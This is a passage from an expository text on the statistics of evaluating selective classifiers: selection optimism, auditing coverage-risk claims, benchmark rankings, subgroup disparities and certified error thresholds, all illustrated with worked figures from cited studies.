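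A longer search does little harm as long as the accepted sets are reasonably large. If the developer had fixed coverage at 5% in advance, the 50 accepted inputs would have met the target, with at most one error, in 28% of samples. Searching over every accepted set of 40 or more inputs raises this only to about 32%, because the sets are nested and share most of their errors. The main danger comes from the smallest accepted sets, at the far left of the curve, and the developer can remove it by fixing a minimum number of accepted inputs in advance.

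### Refuting a claim about a whole menu of rules

Searching also helps a vendor defend a doubtful claim. *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*, by Cieślak and Czyżewski, considers a vendor who claims that some rule on a fixed menu accepts at least a fraction κ of inputs with selective risk at most α. The menu might contain every threshold on a score, or every union of up to K score intervals. An auditor wants to use fresh labelled data to show that the claim is false.

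The auditor has to reject every candidate rule, so picking the best-looking one on half the data and testing it on the other half isn't enough. If that rule fails, the vendor can point to another. Selecting a rule and then testing it is the right procedure for a user who intends to deploy that one rule.

The paper analyses a test of the claim that some rule on a menu has coverage of at least κ and risk of at most α. For each rule, the auditor computes an upper Clopper-Pearson limit on coverage and a lower one on risk. The auditor rejects the claim only if every rule whose upper coverage limit is at least κ has a lower risk limit above α. If the claim is true, some rule meets both conditions, and the auditor can wrongly reject the claim only if one of that rule's two limits is wrong. The test therefore needs no correction for the number of rules on the menu.

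A bigger menu does, however, make false claims harder to refute. For unions of up to K intervals, the number of labelled inputs the auditor needs in the worst case is of the order of

- N ≈ K(1 − κ) / (κγ²), up to logarithmic factors

The risk gap γ measures how false the claim is. Every rule with coverage of at least κ − γ has a true risk of at least α + γ. The result assumes independent inputs, a fixed κ strictly between 0 and 1, a target α that isn't close to 0% or 100%, a large K, and a γ that is small compared with both κ and 1 − κ. Under these conditions, no valid test can do better by more than a logarithmic factor, even if the auditor knows how the scores are distributed.

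The factor K comes from selection optimism. Suppose the auditor divides the scores into k groups and splits each group in two, and a rule accepts one half of every group, which gives 2ᵏ possible rules. Even if all the rules have the same true risk, a vendor who picks the half with the lower measured risk in each group gets a rule that looks better than it is by about √(k/n). The earlier formula gives the same growth, since √(2 ln M) is proportional to √k when M is 2ᵏ. As long as this optimism exceeds γ, some rule will seem to meet the target. A test that never rejects the claim while some rule seems to meet the target therefore needs n on the order of k/γ².

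An auditor who knew exactly which population to expect would need only about √k/γ² inputs. Fewer inputs are also enough if the risk is the same at every score, because a true claim would then require the errors to depend on the score, and the auditor can test for that. Real classifiers don't meet this condition. On each of four sets of classifier outputs, such a test detected dependence in all 200 audits of 500 inputs each.

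The factor (1 − κ)/κ reflects how much the rules can differ. Rules that must each accept 90% of inputs can disagree only about the few they reject, but rules that must accept only 5% can accept completely different inputs. The factor is 0.11 at 90% coverage, 1 at 50% and 19 at 5%, so for the same K and γ the formula requires about 170 times as many inputs at 5% coverage as at 90%.

Cieślak and Czyżewski tested the effect of coverage in simulations where the true risk was 14% at every score and the vendor claimed 10%. They measured how many more inputs the auditor needed for an 80% chance of refuting the claim when the options grew from single intervals to unions of up to four intervals. This increase was 7.7 times smaller at a coverage floor of 95% than at 50%. The basic formula predicts a factor of 19, or about 8 once the theory's logarithmic term is added. The lowest floor they tried was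 30%, so figures for coverages of a few per cent rest on the theory alone.

The same pattern appears on real photographs from ImageNetV2, with unions of up to 16 intervals. With 5,000 labels, the auditor could show that every rule with at least 90% coverage had a risk of 17.7% or more. With 500 labels, this lower bound was typically 13.6%, about a quarter lower. For a minimum coverage of 50%, the same cut in labels reduced the bound by about three quarters, from 4.1% to 1.0%.

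A further experiment used fresh data to check whether such claims stay hard to refute. It used three vision-language models that grade the output of other systems, six acceptance rules and a coverage floor of 60%. A grade counted as a serious error if it differed from the human grade by more than one point. A risk target is "hidden" if no rule meets it, but individual observations have exactly the same distribution as they would in a mixture of populations in each of which some rule does meet it. For each model, the researchers made ten random splits of the data, selected a hidden target on one part and checked it on another. The target was still hidden in 28 of 30 cases.

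One of the three models was then tested against cleaner human grades, each averaged over at least three people. Its count fell from ten out of ten to three out of ten, and the typical range of hidden targets shrank from 5.0 percentage points to 0.3. A range that narrow easily moves away from the selected target when the sample changes. Both counts measure whether a false claim remains hard to refute, not how well a selected threshold's error rate holds up on new data.

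### Experiments that separate choosing from testing

Gangrade, Kag and Saligrama (2020), in *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction*, applied the largest-coverage rule to three image datasets. For three of their four methods, they tried 3,000 to 4,000 combinations of training setting and threshold. For each method, they kept the combination with the highest validation coverage among those that met the error target, then measured its error on separate test images. The table shows the range of test errors across the four methods.

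| Images | Validation set | Test set | Target 2% | Target 1% | Target 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 1.91–2.31% | 1.01–1.09% | 0.48–0.53% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 7,300 | 26,000 | 1.99–2.06% | 0.99–1.04% | 0.49–0.51% |
| Cats & Dogs | 2,000 | 5,000 | 1.94–2.03% | 0.97–0.98% | 0.46–0.49% |

The test error exceeded its target in 18 of the 36 cases, and the largest excess was 0.31 percentage points. These error rates are shares of all inputs, including rejected ones. At the 0.5% target on CIFAR-10, for example, the paper's new method had a test error of 0.51% at 64% coverage, which is a selective risk of 0.8%.

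The search over thousands of combinations seems at first to have left the test result hardly any worse than the validation result. This is partly because coverage never fell below 57%, so even the smallest validation set had about 1,400 accepted images. Many of the combinations also differed only in their threshold and shared most of their errors.

But the agreement is closer than either reason can explain. On Cats & Dogs, a 1% target corresponds to about 20 validation errors, and the error rates of two independent samples of these sizes would typically differ by about 0.25 points, yet all four methods came within 0.03 points of the target. Across all 24 results at the two lower targets, only one missed by more than 0.04 points. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce such close agreement, so the table is weak evidence that tuned thresholds carry over this precisely to new data.

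Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag (2022), in *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*, tested the effect of a small validation set. They trained text classifiers on labels from simple rules, such as one that labels any review containing "good" as positive. Many of these labels are wrong, so the researchers ranked the training examples by how well each label agreed with those of similar texts, and kept only the top-ranked fraction. They used validation data to choose both this fraction, from 10% to 100%, and which saved version of the network to use. The table shows their test accuracies, averaged over seven tasks and two networks.

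| Validation data | All training examples kept | Best fraction chosen | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sets, over 2,500 examples on average | 80.4% | 83.2% | 2.8 points |
| 100 random examples | 79.5% | 82.4% | 2.9 points |

The smaller validation sets lowered accuracy by about 0.9 points, even when there was no fraction to choose. Lang and colleagues conclude that most of the loss came from choosing less reliably among saved versions of the network. Choosing the fraction did little harm because there were only ten options and the gain from a good one was often large, up to 9 points on one task.

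This is somewhat reassuring for developers who choose among a few broad settings, but it doesn't show that 100 examples are enough to set a strict acceptance threshold. The fraction here is the share of training examples kept, and the classifier still classified all 100 validation examples, whereas a selective classifier with 2% coverage would have classified only two.

Selection optimism also shows up in the results with full validation sets. Keeping all the training examples was always an option, so choosing a smaller fraction could never lower validation accuracy, but it lowered average test accuracy in seven of 70 comparisons.

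### Noise and bias in the threshold

A threshold can also miss its target coverage on new data because the developer set it on the images used to train the network. In the SelectiveNet experiments described earlier, a softmax threshold set this way for 75% coverage accepted only 64% of the test images. Neither noise nor selection optimism explains this gap. With 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, sampling noise in coverage is about half a percentage point, and the result varied by only 0.26 points between repetitions.

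Geifman and El-Yaniv tried six coverage targets from 70% to 95%, and the softmax threshold accepted too few images at every one, by 10 to 14 percentage points. Noise would have caused errors in both directions and would have shrunk with more data, but calculating the threshold from more training images wouldn't remove this error. SelectiveNet's own acceptance rule was off by 3.6 points on average, accepting too many images at the four lower targets and too few at the two higher ones.

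Setting the threshold on separate images removes this bias but not selection optimism, which arises on properly separate validation data too.

### What the remedies achieve

Trying fewer candidates helps only a little. Going from 20 independent candidates to 5 lowers the optimism by 38%, about as much as having 2.6 times as many accepted inputs. The developer also has to drop the other 15 before seeing their results, and may discard the best one.

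Choosing a candidate at a higher coverage than the one planned for deployment makes the choice less noisy. In the example with 20 equal candidates, a developer who plans to deploy at 4% coverage could pick the candidate with the lowest risk at 20%. The chosen candidate's measured risk at 4% coverage would then average 2.4% instead of 0.2%. This halves the optimism, but some remains because the 40 highest-scoring inputs are among the 200 used to make the choice. The method also assumes that the best candidate at 20% coverage is among the best at 4%, which fails if the candidates' risk-coverage curves cross.

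Nested splits let a developer choose a candidate and measure its risk on different data without a separate test set. The developer divides the data into five parts, chooses a candidate using four of them, measures its risk on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used once for measurement. With 1,000 inputs and 4% coverage, each part contributes about eight accepted inputs, for a total of about 40. Selection does not bias the pooled error rate downward, but each round may choose a different candidate. The pooled rate therefore estimates the error of the procedure of choosing a candidate from 800 inputs, not that of the one classifier the developer deploys.

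Repeating the splits many times averages out the effect of chance in any one split. But because every split uses the same 1,000 inputs, repetition can't correct for an unusual sample, and the spread between splits understates the real uncertainty.

An untouched test set gives an unbiased result for the winner, but it can still be very noisy. If the developer tests the winner on 40 new accepted inputs, there is a 13% chance that it will again make no errors. Hu and Tang also found noise when they scored the starting and final instructions on 64 questions not used for selection. Using these questions removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many real gains. The test set has to be as large as it would be for a classifier that was fixed from the start.

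Holding back labels for testing also makes the choice of candidate slightly worse. Suppose the developer can label 1,000 accepted inputs for each of the 20 candidates, whose true risks vary around 5% with a standard deviation of 1 point. Using all the labels to choose gives a winner with an expected true risk of about 3.5% and a measured risk of 2.7%. Using half gives a winner with a true risk of about 3.7% and leaves 500 inputs for an unbiased measurement. The loss of 0.2 points is small here, but it can be larger when labels are scarce. When Hu and Tang chose on one half of a 16-question set and confirmed on the other half, the final accuracy was 1.6 points lower than without the check, though the difference could be due to chance.

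Chen and Li describe one case where reusing the validation set is safe. Suppose a developer has chosen a model for its high validation accuracy and wants to know whether an updated version is better. The old model's result on that set is probably too good, which biases the comparison against the update. They prove that a developer who uses a one-sided exact McNemar test on the reused items will approve a useless update at most 5% of the time, provided the developer fixed the recipe for the update before seeing the validation results. Because the old model's answers are already saved, 256 new model runs give 256 paired comparisons. Fresh items would require running both models, so the same number of runs would give only 128. The proof covers accuracy on a common set of items, so it doesn't directly apply to two selective classifiers that accept different inputs.

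Whichever method the developer uses, a test set is no longer held out once its result influences a decision. If the winner does badly and the developer tries the runner-up on the same inputs, the test set has become a second validation set. If every candidate accepts 40 inputs and has a true risk of 5%, a developer who keeps testing candidates until one makes no errors will need about eight attempts on average.

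## What published comparisons can and cannot distinguish

Probability theory gives the amount of noise at a chosen coverage, but only experiments can measure how well a confidence score ranks a real classifier's mistakes. Experimental results contain the same noise, so how much a published ranking means depends on how many inputs each method accepted, how many errors separated the methods, and which source of variation the error bars measured.

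### A benchmark of 18 methods on 44 datasets

Before 2024, comparisons of selective classifiers built on neural networks covered at most seven methods and ten datasets. Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular ones. They trained most networks from scratch and used no text, so the benchmark mainly measures how methods published between 2017 and 2023 perform on images and tables. They split each dataset into 60% for training, 10% for calibration, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

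The benchmark used seven target coverages, from 99% down to 70%. Even at 70%, the smallest test sets leave few accepted inputs. The next table shows how many, calculated from the published training sizes, and adds the counts for the same test sets at 5% coverage, which the benchmark did not include.

| Dataset | Test inputs | Accepted at 70% | Accepted at 5% | 95% upper limit at 5% coverage if all are right |
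|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound images | 156 | 109 | 8 | 31% |
| Retina photographs | 320 | 224 | 16 | 17% |
| Spoken vowels (phoneme) | 634 | 444 | 32 | 8.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12,000 | 8,400 | 600 | 0.5% |
| Forest cover types | 116,202 | 81,341 | 5,810 | 0.05% |

At 5% coverage, only 20 of the 44 test sets would provide the 299 accepted inputs needed to support an upper limit of 1% on the error rate, even with no errors. Extending the benchmark's curves to 5% would therefore have added little information about error rates of around 1% on more than half of the datasets.

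Low coverage can also leave too few errors to compare. Geifman and El-Yaniv stopped at 80% coverage when they tested SelectiveNet on photographs of cats and dogs, because the models made almost no errors at lower coverage. At 95% coverage, they could not statistically distinguish the methods on those photographs.

### What separated the methods

Pugnana and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples from each test set and computed every method's error rate in each. They divided this by the error rate of always guessing the most common class, so that easy and hard datasets would count on the same scale. They then ranked the methods and applied a Friedman test, which asks whether all methods have the same average rank, followed by a Nemenyi test for each pair. Two methods differ significantly in the Nemenyi test if their average ranks are further apart than

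- critical difference = q · √( k(k + 1) / (6N) )

where k is the number of methods, N the number of datasets, and q a constant that allows for the number of pairs. The benchmark has 24 datasets with two classes, on which all 18 methods ran. With q = 3.49, the critical difference is 5.4 places. On the 20 datasets with more classes, where 16 methods ran, it is 5.2 places.

The best method at every coverage was an ensemble that averages the softmax outputs of ten networks. But the group of top methods that the test could not separate had 8 to 14 members. If the analysts had counted each bootstrap sample as a new dataset, the critical difference would have been about half a rank, and such large groups would have been very unlikely. The published group sizes are therefore consistent with a test that used one result per dataset, which is the appropriate unit.

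Pugnana and colleagues conclude that most methods perform equally well once there are enough datasets, but their test supports a weaker claim. With 24 datasets, it would usually fail to detect a typical gap of four places between two methods, so many of the tied methods may differ. Ranks also ignore the size of a difference. At 70% coverage on the datasets with more than two classes, the ensemble's relative error was 0.117, against 0.127 for a single network with the ordinary softmax score. On the two-class datasets, the figures were 0.365 and 0.363 respectively. The ensemble, which requires training ten networks, therefore removed about 8% of the errors on the datasets with more than two classes and none on the two-class datasets.

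The differences at the bottom of the ranking were much larger. One method, REG, trains a second network to predict the classifier's errors. On the datasets with more than two classes, its relative error was 0.256 at both 99% and 70% coverage, while the softmax score's relative error fell by more than a third. A binomial formula could not have predicted that a score trained to find errors would fail to rank them.

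Other results in the benchmark are close to what chance would produce. On the two-class datasets, the methods met or exceeded their target coverage in 40% to 57% of bootstrap samples. A threshold set for the right coverage would fall below the target about half the time, so these figures are no reason to prefer one method over another. With an allowance of two percentage points, the best method met the target in 98% of samples.

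The researchers also showed the image classifiers pictures made of random pixels, which they should always reject. No method rejected them all on every dataset, and on one set of tissue images most methods accepted nearly all of them. An ensemble scored by the disagreement among its ten networks did best, accepting 22% on average, but its selective risk on ordinary images and tables was sometimes significantly worse than that of the leading methods. The gaps between methods on the random-pixel images are large enough that more test images would hardly change them.

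### Training runs and test samples

The bootstrap in this benchmark varies the test inputs but keeps the trained networks fixed, as Pugnana and colleagues acknowledge. They trained each method once per dataset because full cross-validation would have required too much computation. A different random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of its training examples, might have produced a better or worse network. The comparison across datasets includes some of this variation, since each dataset required a new training run, but the error bars for any one dataset do not.

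Many papers on new methods instead train several times with different seeds, test every network on the same images, and report the spread. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2021) gives means and standard deviations over three trials and bolds the best result and any that overlap with it. The table below adds approximate error counts to its CIFAR-10 results at 95% coverage, where each method accepts 9,500 of the 10,000 test images.

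| Method | Selective risk and spread over three trials | Errors in 9,500 | Standard error from the test sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-adaptive training | 3.37 ± 0.05% | 320 | 0.19 points |
| Deep Gamblers | 3.49 ± 0.15% | 332 | 0.19 points |
| SelectiveNet | 4.16 ± 0.09% | 395 | 0.20 points |
| Softmax score | 4.55 ± 0.07% | 432 | 0.21 points |
| Averaged random perturbations (MC-dropout) | 4.58 ± 0.05% | 435 | 0.21 points |

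For the first method, the uncertainty from the test sample is nearly four times the reported spread. All three trained networks are tested on the same 10,000 images, so if those images happen to be slightly easy, the spread doesn't reflect it. Three trials are also too few to measure the spread well. If the results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from half to six times the measured one.

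The methods are tested on the same images, so they share much of their sampling error, and the shared part doesn't affect their ranking. Self-adaptive training and SelectiveNet differ by 75 errors, which is 2.9 standard errors even if we ignore the sharing, so that gap is probably real for networks like these. Self-adaptive training and Deep Gamblers differ by 12 errors, which is not enough to rank them. Error counts fall quickly as coverage decreases. SelectiveNet's 22 errors at 70% coverage give an exact 95% interval of 0.20% to 0.48% for its error rate, and a method with 30 errors on a separate sample would be indistinguishable from it.

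A simple model shows what more seeds can and cannot do. Let σ² be the sampling variance of one network's measured risk, and ρ the correlation between two networks' sampling errors on the same test set. If training itself adds no differences in true risk, the variance of an average over S seeds is

- σ² · [ ρ + (1 − ρ)/S ]

The spread across seeds measures only the second part, and only that part shrinks as S grows. Suppose each network accepts 200 of 10,000 test images, the true risk is 1% and ρ is 0.8. One network's standard error is then 0.70 points. The spread across seeds would be about 0.31 points, which suggests a standard error of 0.18 points for an average over three seeds. The actual standard error is 0.66 points, and adding seeds cannot bring it below 0.63.

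At very low coverage, networks trained with different seeds may accept quite different images, which lowers ρ. The spread over seeds then includes more of the sampling noise, and reporting it as variation in training would misdescribe most of it.

A paper can report the variation from both training seeds and test inputs with little extra work. It can give each seed's result with its accepted and error counts, and an interval from the test inputs for the average over seeds. An analyst who wants one combined interval can extend the paired bootstrap by resampling seeds as well as test inputs, though resampling only three seeds will still be crude. Two more training runs may cost more than a thousand more test labels, or much less, and the formula indicates which would help.

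### A sleep study with 20 people

The sleep study by Song and colleagues has 42,308 half-minute segments of brain recording, but from only 39 nights and 20 people. In each of 20 rounds, the researchers used 15 people to develop the scores, four to set a threshold with at most 5% measured selective risk, and one for testing.

Mean coverage was 31.5% with the softmax score and 50.4% with FixedScale, their final score, which had the highest coverage of the eight scores they compared. The table gives several comparisons with 95% intervals from 10,000 resamples of the 20 people. SELE here is a score trained with a version of the SELE loss, and DuoF fuses two models' probabilities.

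| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval | People for whom the first did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-BCE against softmax, risk at equal counts | −2.91 points | −5.37 to −1.09 | 16 of 20 |
| FixedScale against DuoF, coverage | +6.78 points | 1.54 to 12.76 | 14 of 20 |
| FixedScale against SELE, coverage | +1.05 points | −3.71 to 6.58 | 9 of 20 |
| FixedScale against Linear-BCE, coverage | +1.61 points | −3.67 to 7.30 | not given |

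The first row is strong evidence that learning to predict errors helps. At equal accepted counts for every person, it reduced errors from 1,467 to 867, and most people benefited. The evidence for ranking FixedScale above SELE is weak, because SELE did better for at least as many people as FixedScale did. The evidence for FixedScale's advantage over DuoF is in between. The interval excludes zero, but FixedScale did better for 14 of 20 people, which gives a sign-test p-value of 0.12, so much of the evidence comes from the size of a few people's gains.

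Song and colleagues then repeated the comparison with Linear-BCE inside the development data. They set each threshold on 12 people instead of four, and each person appeared in 15 test results. The coverage gain was almost the same, at 1.65 points, but the interval narrowed to 0.47 to 2.52 points, and coverage rose for 18 of the 20 people. Setting thresholds on only four people had probably caused much of the earlier noise.

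However, the narrower interval describes the same 20 people. The researchers designed FixedScale after an earlier planned analysis of this group had missed its criterion for success, so selection optimism may also have raised the gain. The coverage gain stayed between 1.50 and 2.12 points when any one person was left out, but the accompanying 0.39-point reduction in risk became a 0.08-point increase when one particular person was left out. The coverage gain is therefore better supported than the risk reduction, and data from new sleepers would test it better than further analysis of these 20.

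### Ninety-three patients with rare diseases

*One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that rank possible diagnoses from a patient's recorded findings, such as seizures or short stature. Accepting a patient here means endorsing the top-ranked diagnosis. The paper concentrates on diseases that affect fewer than about one person in 100,000.

They begin by checking whether a target is attainable at all. If the first diagnosis is right for a fraction p of all patients and the system accepts a fraction c, then

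- accuracy on accepted patients ≤ min(1, p/c)

because a score can only select correct answers that already exist. The best of eight small language models was right for 4.6% of 939 patients, or 43 of them. At 10% coverage it would accept 94, so even a perfect score could give an accuracy of only 46%. A hospital that wanted 50% would need a more accurate model, a lower coverage or a longer list of diagnoses for each patient.

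The check uses all 939 patients, so it is less noisy than an accuracy measured on the accepted tenth. The ceiling is exact for the patients in the sample but an estimate for future patients, since 43 correct answers in 939 are compatible with a true rate of 3.3% to 6.1%, and hence with a ceiling of 33% to 61%. The study's conclusion about this model is therefore less certain than its conclusion about the weakest one, which was right for only 0.7% of patients. Three configurations of larger models were right for 16% to 22%, which is more than the accepted tenth, so the ceiling does not rule out any accuracy for them at this coverage.

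Jiang and colleagues also compared scores for Exomiser, a tool clinicians use to rank genes. They ran it without the patients' DNA data and accepted the top tenth of patients, ranked either by the first candidate's score or by the gap between the first and second candidates' scores. The published percentages correspond to the following counts.

| Accepted patients | Number | First gene right | Accuracy |
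|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 939 | 125 | 13.3% |
| Widest gap | 93 | 27 | 29.0% |
| Highest score | 93 | 0 to 4 | 0% to 4.3% |
| Best p-value supplied by Exomiser | 93 | 7 | 7.5% |

The highest score gives a range of accuracies because 228 patients tie for the top value and the result depends on which of them the software takes first. Even the most favourable order gives only four correct answers, so the whole group must contain only four. Random selection from the 939 patients would have given about 30. The highest-scoring patients were therefore much less likely than average to have a correct answer, and chance is not a reasonable explanation.

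Accepting patients by the gap gave 66 errors in 93 patients, against at least 89 when accepting by the highest score. If the two accepted sets are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference in error rates is 14 to 35 percentage points, even with ties broken in the highest score's favour. A difference this large can be detected without thousands of accepted inputs. The result for the p-value is less clear, because the exact interval for its accuracy, 3.1% to 14.9%, includes the 13.3% that random acceptance would give.

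The intervals above don't account for several patients having the same disease. For the gap's accuracy of 29.0%, the exact binomial interval is 20.1% to 39.4%, while the researchers' interval, computed by resampling diseases, is 17.7% to 42.7%, about as wide as 55 independent patients would give. The wider interval still excludes the overall accuracy of 13.3%, so the gap still shows an improvement after the correction, but the accuracy a clinic could expect remains uncertain.

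Shared sources were a bigger problem than sampling error for the researchers' own ranking system, which compares patients' findings with published disease profiles. Many of those profiles drew on the same publications as the patients' records. On a larger set of 4,780 patients, the system was right for 81% of the tenth with the widest gap. That figure comes from a version that removes a finding from the correct profile if the patient's own publication is its only source. When the researchers removed every finding that the publication supported, accuracy on the accepted tenth fell to 12.3%. They consider this second correction too harsh, but the records don't show where between the two figures the true accuracy lies, and resampling the same patients can't show it either.

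### Small groups within the accepted set

A classifier may accept enough test inputs to estimate its overall risk, but hardly any from a minority group. Suppose 5% of 10,000 test inputs belong to one group, and the classifier accepts 2% of the inputs from every group. It accepts 200 inputs in total, but only ten from this group. If it classifies all ten correctly, the upper limit on the group's risk is 26%. If it accepts the group's inputs at a third of that rate, it accepts only about three, and the limit is 63% even if all three are correct.

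Searching for the worst group adds its own bias. With ten groups, each with ten accepted inputs and a true risk of 2%, there is an 87% chance that at least one group will have a measured risk of 10% or more. An evaluator who reports the worst group at each coverage will therefore usually find a disparity when groups are this small, even if their true risks are equal.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, avoided this by choosing the group with the lowest accuracy at full coverage and tracking it as coverage fell. In their five large datasets, a feature tends to occur with the answer but doesn't determine it. In chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around the lungs often have a chest tube, so a network may learn to look for the tube and miss untreated patients.

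Average accuracy rose as coverage fell on all five datasets, but accuracy in the worst group did not improve as much. On photographs labelled by hair colour, it fell. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. On the other three datasets, the worst group's accuracy both rose and fell, and Jones and colleagues warn that the estimates at low coverage are noisy because few predictions remain. The evidence that the worst group's accuracy falls or lags is firmer at moderate coverage.

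A group that is harder at full coverage will usually remain harder among accepted inputs, even if the score treats everyone alike. To allow for this, Jones and colleagues built a reference that accepts the same numbers of right and wrong predictions as the real classifier, but draws them at random regardless of group. Let a be the share of all correct predictions that the classifier accepts, b the share of all wrong ones, and r_g the group's error rate at full coverage. The reference's expected selective risk in the group is then approximately

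- b · r_g / [ a(1 − r_g) + b · r_g ]

In their experiments, the real classifiers did substantially worse than this reference in the worst group.

The same calculation works on the sleep data, for which Song and colleagues publish counts by true sleep stage. The stages include N1 (the lightest sleep), N3 (the deepest) and REM (sleep with rapid eye movements). FixedScale accepted 64% of the correct predictions and 9.7% of the wrong ones.

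| True stage | Error rate at full coverage | Accepted | Errors | Selective risk | Risk in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake | 18.8% | 4,827 | 41 | 0.8% | 3.4% |
| N1 | 70.4% | 288 | 269 | 93.4% | 26.5% |
| N2 | 24.5% | 10,899 | 305 | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| N3 | 6.7% | 3,690 | 111 | 3.0% | 1.1% |
| REM | 24.3% | 1,751 | 256 | 14.6% | 4.6% |

The overall risk of 4.6% meets the 5% target, but the classifier mislabels nearly all the N1 stretches it accepts. The reference would accept about 529 correct N1 predictions, while the real score accepted 19. Across repeated random draws, the reference count has a standard deviation of only about 14. Even if correlation within people multiplied the variance by 40, 19 would still be more than five standard deviations below 529. The classifier is seldom confident that a stretch is N1, so the N1 stretches it accepts are mostly ones it confidently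 mistakes for another stage. The 3.0% for N3 departs much less from its reference, and with 20 people it is harder to be sure of.

Differences in coverage between groups are easier to measure than differences in risk, because coverage is estimated from all members of a group rather than only the accepted ones. In seven datasets where the rarer class made up at most a quarter of the inputs, Pugnana and colleagues divided that class's share of the accepted inputs by its share of all inputs. At 70% coverage, this ratio was below one half for 11 of the 18 methods. SelectiveNet had the lowest ratio, averaging 0.375. At that ratio, a test set of 2,466 online shopping sessions with 382 in the rarer class would have about 100 rarer-class sessions among the 1,726 accepted. If the ratio stayed the same at 5% coverage, about seven would be accepted.

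In the rare-disease study by Jiang and colleagues, the system accepted none of the 217 patients with only one or two recorded findings at 10% coverage. If it had accepted these patients at the overall rate of 10%, the chance of accepting none would be about one in eight billion. It accepted 24.6% of patients with more than 15 findings. Yet its first diagnosis was right for 19.4% of the patients with one or two findings, not far below the 24.0% for those with eight to eleven. The gap between its first two candidates tends to grow with the number of findings, so patients at their first appointment can rarely be accepted, however good the diagnosis. The test leaves little doubt that the system excludes patients with one or two findings disproportionately, but it can't be used to measure selective risk for them because none were accepted.

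## Experiments with guaranteed error limits and few labels

A certificate is a threshold with a guarantee that, at a stated confidence level, the true selective risk is no higher than a target. Choosing the threshold that accepts the most inputs while meeting the target on calibration data gives no such guarantee, because selection optimism makes some thresholds look better than they are. A certificate allows for this by including a safety margin, which grows with the number of thresholds tried. If the classifier accepts few calibration inputs, the margin is so wide that often no threshold qualifies.

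### How a certificate is made

The developer needs a trained classifier, a fixed score and a calibration set that was not used to build either. The procedure has four steps.

1. Fix G candidate thresholds before looking at any calibration labels.
2. For each threshold, count the accepted calibration inputs and the errors among them.
3. For each threshold, compute the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on selective risk, using a failure probability of δ/G instead of δ.
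4. Among the thresholds whose limit is no higher than the target α, issue the one that accepts the most inputs. If there are none, issue no certificate and accept nothing.

Dividing δ by G is called a Bonferroni correction. Each limit is too low with probability at most δ/G, so the chance that any of the G limits is too low is at most δ. If none is too low, every threshold that passes step 4 meets the target, and the developer can pick any of them. The candidates can share the same calibration inputs because this bound holds even when the limits aren't independent. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proves the guarantee in this form for language models that decline to answer.

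The guarantee applies to the true risk, not the error rate measured in a particular test. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) mistakenly states that a certified threshold's measured test error exceeds the target with probability at most δ. If the target is 10% and a certified threshold has a true risk of 9%, the measured error rate will exceed 10% in about 29% of tests with 100 accepted inputs.

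In *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried every calibration score as a threshold, with an uncorrected 90% limit for each, and state that this gives no overall guarantee. The measured error met the 10% target in 76% to 86% of test splits, depending on the model and dataset. Some of the misses may be test noise, since in one setting the system accepted an average of only about 17 of 900 test claims.

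### The smallest accepted set that can earn a certificate

A certificate is easiest to get when the classifier makes no errors on the accepted calibration inputs. The zero-error limit given earlier, with δ/G in place of δ, is then 1 − (δ/G)^(1/m), which meets the target α if

- m ≥ log(G/δ) / ( −log(1 − α) )

With α = δ = 10% and 20 thresholds, log(200) is 5.30 and −log(0.9) is 0.105, a ratio of 50.3, so the minimum is 51 accepted inputs with no errors. For a 5% target at 95% confidence over 315 candidates, the ratio is 8.75/0.0513, or 170.6, so the minimum is 171. The table gives more cases at 95% confidence.

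| Target | 1 threshold | 20 thresholds | 315 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 57 | 84 |
| 5% | 59 | 117 | 171 |
| 1% | 299 | 597 | 871 |

The minimum number of accepted calibration inputs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate thresholds, so going from 20 candidates to 315 raises it by less than half. Tightening the error target from 10% to 1% multiplies it by about ten. At low coverage, the calibration set must be much larger than this minimum because few of its inputs are accepted. Certifying a 1% target at 5% coverage with 20 candidates takes nearly 12,000 calibration inputs, even if the classifier gets every accepted one right.

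Guaranteeing an error limit takes many more accepted calibration inputs when the classifier gets some of them wrong. *Certified by Abstention*, by Arjun Balaji, calculates that with α = δ = 10% and 20 thresholds, a classifier needs 51 accepted calibration inputs if it makes no errors on them and about 195 if it is wrong on 5%.

### The first certificates for deep networks

Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced certificates for deep networks in 2017 with an algorithm called Selection with Guaranteed Risk. It sorts the calibration inputs by score and tests the threshold in the middle. If the upper limit is below the target, the algorithm searches at higher coverage; otherwise, it searches at lower coverage. Each test halves the remaining range, so with 5,000 calibration images the algorithm tests only 13 thresholds and divides δ by 13. Jürgens and colleagues still used this algorithm for their molecule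 problem in 2026.

With a target error of 1% and δ = 0.1%, the algorithm accepted 78.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images and misclassified 0.92% of those. The 2017 paper gives 38 such results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the test error was below the target in every one.

The published upper limits are tighter than the method allows. In the 1% case, the classifier accepted about 3,911 calibration images and got about 31 wrong. For these counts, the exact upper limit is about 1.5% at a failure probability of 0.1% divided by 13, and still 1.3% without the division. The paper's limit of 0.99% has a failure probability of about 12% even for a single threshold. The gap is wider at the paper's lowest coverage, on CIFAR-100, where the classifier got about 12 of 1,005 accepted images wrong. The exact limit there is 3.1%, but the published limit is 1.97%. The test results are good evidence that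 the thresholds worked on these images, but the calibration counts don't support a confidence level of 99.9%.

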